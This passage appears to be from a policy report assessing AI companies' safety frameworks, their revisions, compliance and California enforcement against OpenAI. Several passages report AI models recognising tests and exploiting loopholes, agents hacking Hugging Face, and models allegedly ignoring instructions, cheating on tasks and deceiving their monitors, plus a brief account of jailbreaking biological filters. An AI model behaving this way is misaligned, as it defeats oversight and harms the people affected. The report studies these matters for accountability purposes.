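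Google and OpenAI had responded to the December edition in more general terms. Google told The Independent that its framework has specific protocols for identifying and reducing severe risks before they materialise. OpenAI said it was working with independent experts on safeguards and testing its models rigorously. xAI's reply to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), "Legacy media lies", seemed to be automated. None of these statements answers the 2026 panel's questions about who can stop a release.

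### How far to trust the grades

The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential and publishes only averages. This may help reviewers be frank, but it hides how much they disagreed. Three reviewers who give a company a B, a C and a D produce the same average as three who all give it a C. A reader could be fairly confident in the grade if all three reviewers agreed, but if they were split, it would depend heavily on who was on the panel.

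With so few reviewers, one person's opinion can change a result. Suppose five reviewers graded a domain and one raised OpenAI's grade from a C to a B. OpenAI's average for the domain would rise by 0.2 and its overall score by about 0.03, enough to turn its overall C into a C+.

The reviewers also tend to share a point of view. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members are very worried about advanced AI. One of the ten indicators for information sharing records whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could reasonably reject that proposal and still manage its own risks well. This indicator has little effect on the overall score, though, since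 it would make up less than 2% of the total if the reviewers gave all ten equal weight.

A panel of worried experts would probably grade every company harshly, which would affect the grades more than the ranking. Policymakers should therefore be more cautious about citing Anthropic's C+ as a measure of how safe the company is than about saying that the panel preferred its practices to Meta's. The ranking could still favour companies that talk about extreme risks the way the reviewers do.

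The ranking could also be biased towards companies that talk to the institute. The five that answered the survey took the top five places. Companies with better practices may be more willing to describe them, or answering may have given the reviewers more to reward. Responding to the survey is also one of the indicators. The institute acknowledges that it depends mainly on public information, can't independently verify what companies tell it, and may have trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice.

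The evidence on frameworks was also incomplete. The institute listed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its legal compliance framework, but only the Preparedness Framework for OpenAI, although OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework six days before the cut-off. Anthropic and Meta have since revised their frameworks, so the grades do not cover the current versions.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

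World leaders asked for a shared scientific assessment of AI at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The British government commissioned the resulting International AI Safety Report, and the government's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, according to the report's Office of the Chair. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

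Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that edition with a team of more than 30 people. Specialists reviewed the early drafts. A later draft went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers considered the comments but had full control over the text. They made no policy recommendations.

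This process brings in a much wider range of interests than the Index does. Eight of the twelve companies in METR's count of published frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, provided reviewers. The report lists China, India and the United Kingdom among the countries that nominated panel members, but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

### What the report concludes about frameworks

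The *International AI Safety Report* added two shorter Key Updates in late 2025 because the field was moving too fast for an annual report. The Second Key Update (Bengio, 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management. Its official announcement, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (PR Newswire, 2025), reported that the number of companies with safety frameworks had more than doubled that year, but that the frameworks' effectiveness in practice remained uncertain.

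The 2026 edition counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. It notes that most risk management is still voluntary and that evidence of how well it works in practice remains limited.

Some of the report's evidence on if-then commitments is encouraging. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. An if-then commitment should work this way, with uncertainty leading to more caution. But the example does not show that the safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

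Other evidence is less favourable to if-then commitments. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Companies could therefore miss dangerous abilities.

In a foreword, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, described if-then commitments, capability thresholds and model evaluations as practical approaches, but called the world's risk management frameworks immature, with few quantitative benchmarks. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* was blunter, reporting that existing safety practices were insufficient and could not keep up with the technology.

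An annual synthesis also ages quickly. In February, the report said AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. By April, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws without human guidance. Bengio and colleagues do not appear to have published another Key Update between February and early December.

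The United Nations has since started a broader assessment. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July, covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and the governance of AI. Bengio also co-chairs this panel. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI but may get it too late to act. The International AI Safety Report describes a similar "evidence dilemma" and adds that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

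### Using the grades and the synthesis together

A legislator deciding whether to follow Illinois in requiring independent audits could use the Index to see how much such a law would change companies' practices. Its reviewers found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and they criticised both Google DeepMind and Meta for having no audit of their frameworks. But the grades don't show whether audits would reduce the risk. For that, the legislator would need the International AI Safety Report, which assesses the evidence for safety practices in general but does not rate how well each company follows them.

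The two publications agree that companies' commitments are mostly voluntary and that testing has serious weaknesses. Some of the same people were involved in both, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. Russell graded companies for the Index and was a senior adviser to the report. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote SaferAI's study of frameworks, led one of the report's chapters, and SaferAI supplied indicators and evidence for the Index. However, reviewers from the companies had a chance to challenge the report's claims about testing.

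The report and the Index differ more on whether companies' safety commitments are improving. The report said in February that industry commitments had expanded, whereas the Index said in July that leading companies were retreating from theirs. Both can be true, since the report counted companies with frameworks and the Index's reviewers judged how strong the promises were. The timing also matters, because Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause three weeks after the report came out.

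A deeper disagreement is over how much anyone knows about what works. The Index's reviewers recommend numerical thresholds, independent audits and firm promises to pause, and they mark companies down for lacking them. The recommendations are sensible, but the report's finding that real-world evidence is limited applies to them too. A company that followed all of them would get a better grade, but nobody could yet say how much it had reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

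Bengio's personal views are closer to those of the Index's reviewers than the report's neutral tone might suggest. He said in September 2026 that the companies building the most powerful AI admit it poses catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, its chair, so a policymaker who quotes the speech should not present it as the conclusion of 100 experts.

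## How the promises changed from version to version

A score or grade applies to one version of a framework, and companies keep rewriting their frameworks. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. A new version might fix a mistake or drop an inconvenient promise, and someone who reads only the new text can't tell which. Most companies describe their changes somewhere, such as in a changelog or blog post, so it matters whether these accounts are complete.

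In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much they leave out. Zhu collected the public versions of the frameworks from all twelve companies in METR's count. Seven had published more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve of their revisions.

### The silent revision rate

Zhu looked for *material changes*, which alter what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firm it is, what the company must disclose, or what happens as a result. Changing "will" to "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn about each change.

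A change to a commitment is *announced* if the account makes its direction clear. It is *partially announced* if the account covers the commitment but not how it changed. For example, Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its changelog lists "adjusting the update cadence", which could mean more often or less often. If the account omits the change, the change is *silent*.

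The *silent revision rate* is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. The strict version counts partially announced changes as silent, and the lenient version does not:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's update from version 3.0 to 3.1, in April 2026, is an example. Zhu traced it separately from the twelve main revisions and found 61 commitments. Four were weaker, one was new, and the other 56 had not materially changed. Anthropic published a *redline*, a copy of the policy with every edit marked, which showed all five material changes, so both rates were zero.

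Zhu then set the redline aside and used only Anthropic's two written summaries. They announced three of the changes. They mentioned a fourth, about how the company uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, without giving its direction. They left out the fifth, which concerned the internal models that a Risk Report must cover. The rates were therefore:

strict rate = (1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 40%

lenient rate = 1 ÷ 5 = 20%

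In its summary, Anthropic described two minor clarifications, made after comments from readers, and some smaller edits "for style and clarity". A careful reader could find the other changes in the redline, but it did not show which edits mattered. Anthropic published no explanation of whether the last two changes made the policy stronger or weaker.

### What the study found

Four of the twelve revisions were by xAI, which published no account of any of them, so they have no silent revision rate. The other eight contained 392 material changes. The companies announced 140, partially announced 134 and left out 118, which gives a strict rate of 64% and a lenient rate of 30%:

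(118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

118 ÷ 392 = 30%

| Revision | Material changes | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) | Weakened, among changes to existing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
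| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | No account | No account | 65% |

Across all twelve revisions, companies mostly loosened existing commitments while adding new ones. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. If the 173 new commitments are included, such changes make up about 48% of all material changes.

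Companies were also more likely to leave weakenings unannounced (70% on the strict reading) than strengthenings (52%). For example, OpenAI promised in its 2023 framework to keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments. The 2025 version has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluations, and OpenAI did not list this change among the twelve items in its changelog.

Several companies dropped numbers that outsiders could have used to check on them. Google DeepMind's threshold for faster AI research used to include the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, but version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". The company said in its announcement that it had sharpened its definitions. In June 2026 xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with general criteria for accepting risk. Naver dropped its fixed testing schedule, which SaferAI had singled out as good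 practice, but it announced the change.

Companies also replaced nine files without giving them a new version number. Most of these edits corrected typos or links. The exception was Meta, which narrowed the scope of its framework. The original February 2025 version covered models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but the March replacement covered only models that exceed them.

Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and its direction. A company can currently satisfy both California's SB 53 and the European Code with a general description. A list would take little extra work, since the people who edit the framework already know which sentences they changed. The strict rate was 60% before SB 53 took effect and 67% afterwards, but with only three revisions before and five after, this shows little about the law's effect.

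### How reliable the figures are

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first round of coding. Zhu checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. When Claude later repeated the work three times, at least one run disagreed with the existing codes on 249 rows. Resolving these disagreements cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30% and the strict rate from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on where a coder draws the line between a vague mention and no mention.

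Zhu was the only human coder, and also wrote the coding rules and held the hypothesis being tested. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a company had announced a change was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Agreement was above 0.9 on whether a change was material and on how the commitment had changed, so the finding that most changes to existing promises weaken them is more reliable than the estimates of how often companies changed promises without announcing it.

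Zhu's coding inflates the share of weakenings because it counts a change as a weakening even if the change also strengthens the commitment in another way. For example, Meta's rule for high-risk models used to begin "Do not release" and now begins "Deploy with mitigations". But the new text also requires strong evidence that the safeguards withstand attack, and both versions allow release once the risk is moderate. Without the 54 mixed changes like this one, the share of weakenings falls to 70%. If all 54 counted as strengthenings, it would be about 58%.

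The difference in how openly companies disclosed weakenings and strengthenings is less certain. On the lenient reading it almost disappears, since companies left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. They were vaguer, though, about the weakenings they did mention. On the strict reading, the difference appeared in seven of the eight revisions, but some revisions had very few strengthenings to compare; OpenAI's, for example, had only two.

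The rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu grouped changes by section, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. A silent change may also be an oversight rather than concealment, since staff who write a changelog could describe the themes they had in mind and miss individual sentences that changed.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's version 3.0 had more material changes than any other revision in the study. It is also the only revision since May 2025 for which the company didn't publish a redline.

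The best-known change was that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which it had already weakened once. In 2023 it promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it instead promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if the required safeguards weren't ready. In the changelog, Anthropic nevertheless described itself as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

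Some of the promise survived until 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and it included a promise to pause training in some cases until security was good enough. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed both passages. People on both sides of the dispute often call the old commitment "implied", because an exception in the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones.

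Anthropic also stopped setting out escalating AI Safety Levels for future models. The old policy tied each threshold to a level of safeguards but left the higher levels largely undefined. The company now considers lists of controls for future models too rigid, and instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make about its safeguards.

The third major loss was Anthropic's unilateral promise of very strong security. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically sped up AI research would have required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop governments from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic wrote at the time that it believed its required safeguards were achievable "with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later, it wrote that some might be "outright impossible" without collective action, and moved this level of security to its recommendations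 for the whole industry.

Other changes got less attention. Version 2.2 had a list of dangers that might need stronger safeguards, and cyberattacks were the only entry. Anthropic removed the list without mentioning this in its account of the revision. It also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the framework, along with an earlier threshold for models that could replace an entry-level researcher. At that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level.

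In return, Anthropic added the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Risk Reports and limited external review.

### Karnofsky's case for the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and later led the rewrite at Anthropic. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he gave a fuller defence of it than the company did. His argument has roughly six premises:

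1. Getting one company to pause by itself was never a core aim. The policies were supposed to push companies to build safeguards, try out rules that governments could adopt, and create more agreement about the risks.
2. A pause by Anthropic alone would not make the others slow down. Some companies close behind would see it as an opportunity.
3. The next safeguards were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders thought models could well cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then without a pause, possibly of several years, or something equally drastic.
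4. Crossing a threshold would not persuade anyone else to act. Anthropic strengthened its biological safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high.
5. The old promise put pressure on the company's judgement. If deciding that a model had crossed a threshold would force Anthropic to stop, staff had a strong incentive to decide that it hadn't.
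6. Ambitious but achievable goals get more done than impossible ones. Karnofsky's main example is resistance to jailbreaks, which the old policy made a priority across the company.

The second and third premises make a good case against an unconditional promise to pause, since a company should probably stop making a promise that it can't keep and that wouldn't help if kept. But both premises are predictions, and the company making them benefits if people believe them.

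The fifth premise is important, but it supports other solutions too. Any threshold with expensive consequences, including one set by law, creates pressure to deny that a model has reached it. Anthropic could have reduced the pressure by letting an outside body decide whether a model had reached the threshold. Karnofsky replies that external review is still experimental and that suitable reviewers are hard to find. He also thinks Anthropic's past decisions were reasonable despite the pressure, but outsiders have limited means of checking this.

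The example behind the sixth premise is disputed. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person estimated that anyone could jailbreak any model for a specific dangerous question in about ten hours. The demonstration behind this estimate turned out to involve a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's safeguards did not cover at the time. The people behind it said they later got past the biological filters too, after about 40 hours of work, using a flaw that has since been patched. This suggests that the safeguards slowed attackers but did not keep determined ones out.

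### The objections

The most common complaint in the comments was that Anthropic had broken a promise. One commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving this impression, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what. An Anthropic employee in the thread argued that the policy had clearly stated when the company would pause, and that this was different from saying the policy would never change.

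That distinction is correct but doesn't resolve the complaint. People rely on a promise to pause because they expect it to hold when pausing would hurt the company. A promise the company can remove before then gives them little assurance. It is also awkward that version 2.2 repeated the public commitment three months after Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025.

Another objection is that Anthropic should have known from the start that it could not protect its models from governments. One commenter had been saying so for years and recalled Anthropic employees dismissing the concern. This may have affected decisions outside the company, because some people supported racing ahead of China on the assumption that China could not steal the results. If the commenter is right, Anthropic should never have made the promise, and removing it was a late correction.

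Several people also objected that Anthropic treats weak political support for regulation as something it can't change, when its own public statements affect that support. An Anthropic employee replied that Risk Reports and recommendations for the industry are ways to build that support.

Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent". This is close to true of pausing, but the new policy does commit Anthropic to publishing Risk Reports and maintaining its current biological safeguards. Mowshowitz also thought that ending the experiment was better than pretending it still worked. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, Chris Painter, METR's policy director, saw the change as a sign that Anthropic was shifting into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing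 risk could not keep up with AI.

GovAI's analysis says that its two authors started out rather negative about the rewrite and became more positive. They think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the commitment would have caused a scandal, while a Risk Report that admits to high risk probably won't. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They preferred openly dropping the promise to pausing and falling behind, and also to keeping the promise and using its exception, which would have encouraged the company to play down its own contribution to the risk.

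GovAI also suggests promises Anthropic could have made regardless of its competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability. This is probably the most useful criticism of the rewrite. Karnofsky explains why Anthropic might drop promises that would make it fall behind, but the ones GovAI suggests would put it at very little disadvantage.

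### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic's old exception had become broader. According to GovAI, the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version applied if any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

The main clauses differ in what a competitor has to do and in whether the company may weaken its safeguards or must strengthen them:

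| Framework | Situation | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second version | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | No rival will soon have a "highly capable" model | Must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Every rival with such a model can make that argument | Must at least match their protections, and delay until it does |
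| Anthropic, version 3.0 | A rival has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |
| OpenAI, version 2 | A rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, within limits |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | No particular event required | May consider marginal risk when deciding on deployment |
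| Meta, 2025 | The same dangerous help is available elsewhere | Could argue that its model does not "uniquely" enable the harm |

OpenAI's clause is the narrowest of those that allow weaker safeguards because it requires an actual release, which outsiders can usually see. OpenAI also listed the clause in its changelog. Google DeepMind's provision, which was not in version 2.0, has no such requirement, so it would be much harder to tell when the company had relied on it.

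OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's old one both permit weaker safeguards if a single company is careless. One careless company can also release Anthropic from its new promise to match its rivals, which applies only if every rival with a highly capable model has strong protections. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic would also have to judge what its competitors have built in private. Karnofsky acknowledges that these promises probably have little effect either way.

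GovAI's analysis describes the overall change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong promises that it could weaken if others were careless. It now starts with weaker promises that it will strengthen if others are careful or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches could in principle produce the same safeguards, but when nobody knows what competitors are doing, the weaker promises now apply instead of the stronger ones.

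### Weaker promises and weaker safeguards

A company can weaken a promise without weakening any safeguard it uses. GovAI stresses that version 3.0 did not lower Anthropic's existing protections. Anthropic stopped promising ASL-4 security, but that was a future standard it had never clearly defined. Zhu's figures cover only the text of the frameworks, so they don't show that companies now protect their models less well than before.

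Promises that a company drops can still matter later. Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised ASL-4 security once it reached a certain threshold, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. In November 2026 it said it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which began as its working definition of the old threshold and has since been revised. Because of that revision, the old rule might not have applied in quite the same way, but the promise could have taken effect within nine months of being dropped.

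Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models later in November. Since April, its policy had stated explicitly that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which also leaves it largely free to decide when to end a pause.

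## Whether companies keep their published promises

Anyone can check whether a company published a document by the date it promised, but outsiders have a much harder time telling whether it protected a model's weights or tested the model as carefully as it said it would. Evaluators with private access can see more, but most of the public evidence comes from what companies publish or admit, and from what emerges after something goes wrong.

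### The 2023 White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first comprehensive study of whether AI companies keep their promises. It scores 16 companies on their public record up to the end of 2024. The pledges it covers are older than most frameworks. The White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased weights and report publicly on what their models can do.

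The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company gives access to model weights only to staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored 16 companies on every indicator, 480 company-indicator pairs in all, using only documents the companies had published. The whole team settled disagreements. A company got a point if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described. A zero meant the researchers had found no such evidence, not that they had found a breach.

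The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

High scores don't show that the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, for example, but they would probably have done so anyway to attract customers. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government.

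Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none met all three indicators, which covered cybersecurity, detecting insider threats and limiting staff access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right, because the five companies that scored above zero earned at most two points each, which is at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%.

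These scores could easily understate what companies do in private. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in full and received no credit. Companies also have good reason to keep quiet about security, since details could help a thief. Some of the companies that scored zero mostly don't develop models and may have had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues think it is still fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because the promises were public. They add that at least one company met each security indicator, which suggests that the others could say more without much risk.

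The scores could also be too generous. A company's documents may describe practices that its staff don't follow, and the researchers excluded leaks and press reports that might have shown this. They gave credit for a good step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

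The vague wording of the commitments made them harder to score. In one, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which could mean almost anything. The two researchers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 pairs, partly because of such wording. Their 76% agreement was about midway between perfect agreement and the roughly 50% expected if each had guessed "yes" about half the time. If two careful people with the same text and documents can't agree on whether a company kept a promise, it will be hard to prove that the company broke it.

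### Late and missing documents

Promises to publish something are easier to check, but in 2025 companies could still dispute whether they had broken them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, that March and published its model card (Google's equivalent of a system card) about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. The White House commitment on public reporting set no deadline, so Google could say it had kept the promise. But people were already using the model during those three weeks, when information about its risks would have been most useful.

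OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. The version of the White House commitments that OpenAI signed covered models more powerful than the "current industry frontier" and gave GPT-4 as an example. Whether the release broke those commitments depends on what date "current" refers to. If it refers to July 2023, when OpenAI signed, the commitments covered GPT-4.1. If it refers to the date of each release, they probably didn't, because OpenAI had already released stronger models.

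xAI missed a date that it had set for itself. It had signed the Seoul commitments, which called for a framework by February 2025, and it published a draft that month. The draft applied only to future models, and xAI said that a revised version would follow within three months. The final framework came out in August, about three months late. xAI does not appear to have explained the delay publicly.

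None of these lapses led to a penalty, since the promises were voluntary. Watchdog groups now look for similar lapses by comparing companies' promises with what they have published. The Midas Project, for example, has run a public tracker of the Seoul commitments. This kind of tracking works well for finding missed deadlines and missing documents, but it can't show whether a company followed its testing procedures.

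### Anthropic's account of its own lapses

In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic described its first review of how well it had followed its policy and said it had fallen short in "a small number of instances".

Anthropic finished one set of evaluations three days late. It also replaced some of the placeholder tests in its policy and was unclear about how and where to record such changes. Some of its tests left out standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In a fuller account, Anthropic added that it had not designed its tests to establish the safety buffer its policy called for, a margin between what a model can do and the level at which it becomes dangerous.

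Anthropic concluded that these lapses posed minimal risk. It said it had used the three extra days to improve the evaluations, which seems a reasonable excuse for a short delay. The last two problems matter more. If a test underestimates a model, the company may not notice that the model has crossed a threshold, and a buffer is meant to allow for such errors. Anthropic said its tests still showed that its models were far enough from the thresholds, but that conclusion depended on the tests whose weaknesses it had just described.

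Anthropic concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and that its policy needed more flexibility. That flexibility makes sense for a three-day delay, but it also means that a similar lapse might not breach the new policy.

Outsiders would have struggled to find most of these problems, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. A company that never checked its compliance would have a cleaner public record than Anthropic's, so having no admitted breaches is weak evidence that a company keeps its promises.

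### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach High for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment for models at that level. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Because SB 53, California's AI safety law, had taken effect the month before, the group also accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

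OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, it said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cybersecurity skills with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified its meaning in the system card.

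As written, the rule applies to models rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework, which explains the rule by describing a model that can both hack skilfully and act alone for long periods, but the reason for a rule is not usually an extra condition for applying it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, read the documents and said they didn't look ambiguous.

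OpenAI's position is weak even if its reading is right. The company said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In other cases, OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that it had, and the same caution here would have meant applying the safeguards.

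OpenAI could also have clarified the wording before the release, since SB 53 lets companies revise their frameworks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires little more than that a company choose its own safety plan, follow it and be honest about it.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no public finding appears to have followed. A similar complaint would now face another obstacle, because the Frontier Governance Framework has replaced the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's official framework under SB 53.

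### Enforcement in California

Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own framework (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). Groups like the Midas Project can complain but can't sue under the law. California does not appear to have brought any case under it by early December 2026.

The Hugging Face incident in July showed that SB 53's incident-reporting requirement is narrow. The state said that the break-in by OpenAI's models did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Before SB 53 passed, legislators limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, as a California State Assembly analysis explains. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

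The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Pho that Governor Newsom had been wrong to veto SB 1047. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, after lobbying against it the year before. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

California eventually took OpenAI to court under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and sent the company a subpoena at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for violating the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. News reports of the complaint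 mention no claim under SB 53.

The lawsuit still concerns OpenAI's promises, because Bonta alleges that the company's public assurances about safety were deceptive. He says OpenAI knew that its models ignored instructions, cheated on tasks and tried to deceive the systems monitoring them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). This claim avoids some of the difficulties of SB 53, since Bonta doesn't have to show that the hack was a reportable incident or settle what an ambiguous sentence in a framework means. But he must show that OpenAI misled people or acted unfairly, and no court has ruled on any of it yet.

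OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with the attorney general. But California says in its complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

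According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If this is right, any assessment based only on what companies publish, such as the study by Wang and colleagues, would have missed the rest. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, and it is unclear whether OpenAI had promised to disclose them all.

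The financial penalties could be small. The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The total would be far higher if the court counted every user whom OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and wants court orders forcing the company to change its practices. For a company of OpenAI's size, those orders would probably matter more than the fines.

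In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a private citizen in Hawaii describes making a similar argument in a public nuisance suit. The suit seeks to pause OpenAI's products in Hawaii until the company does what it has said is needed for safety, including restoring an earlier pledge to spend 20 percent of its resources on alignment and safety research.

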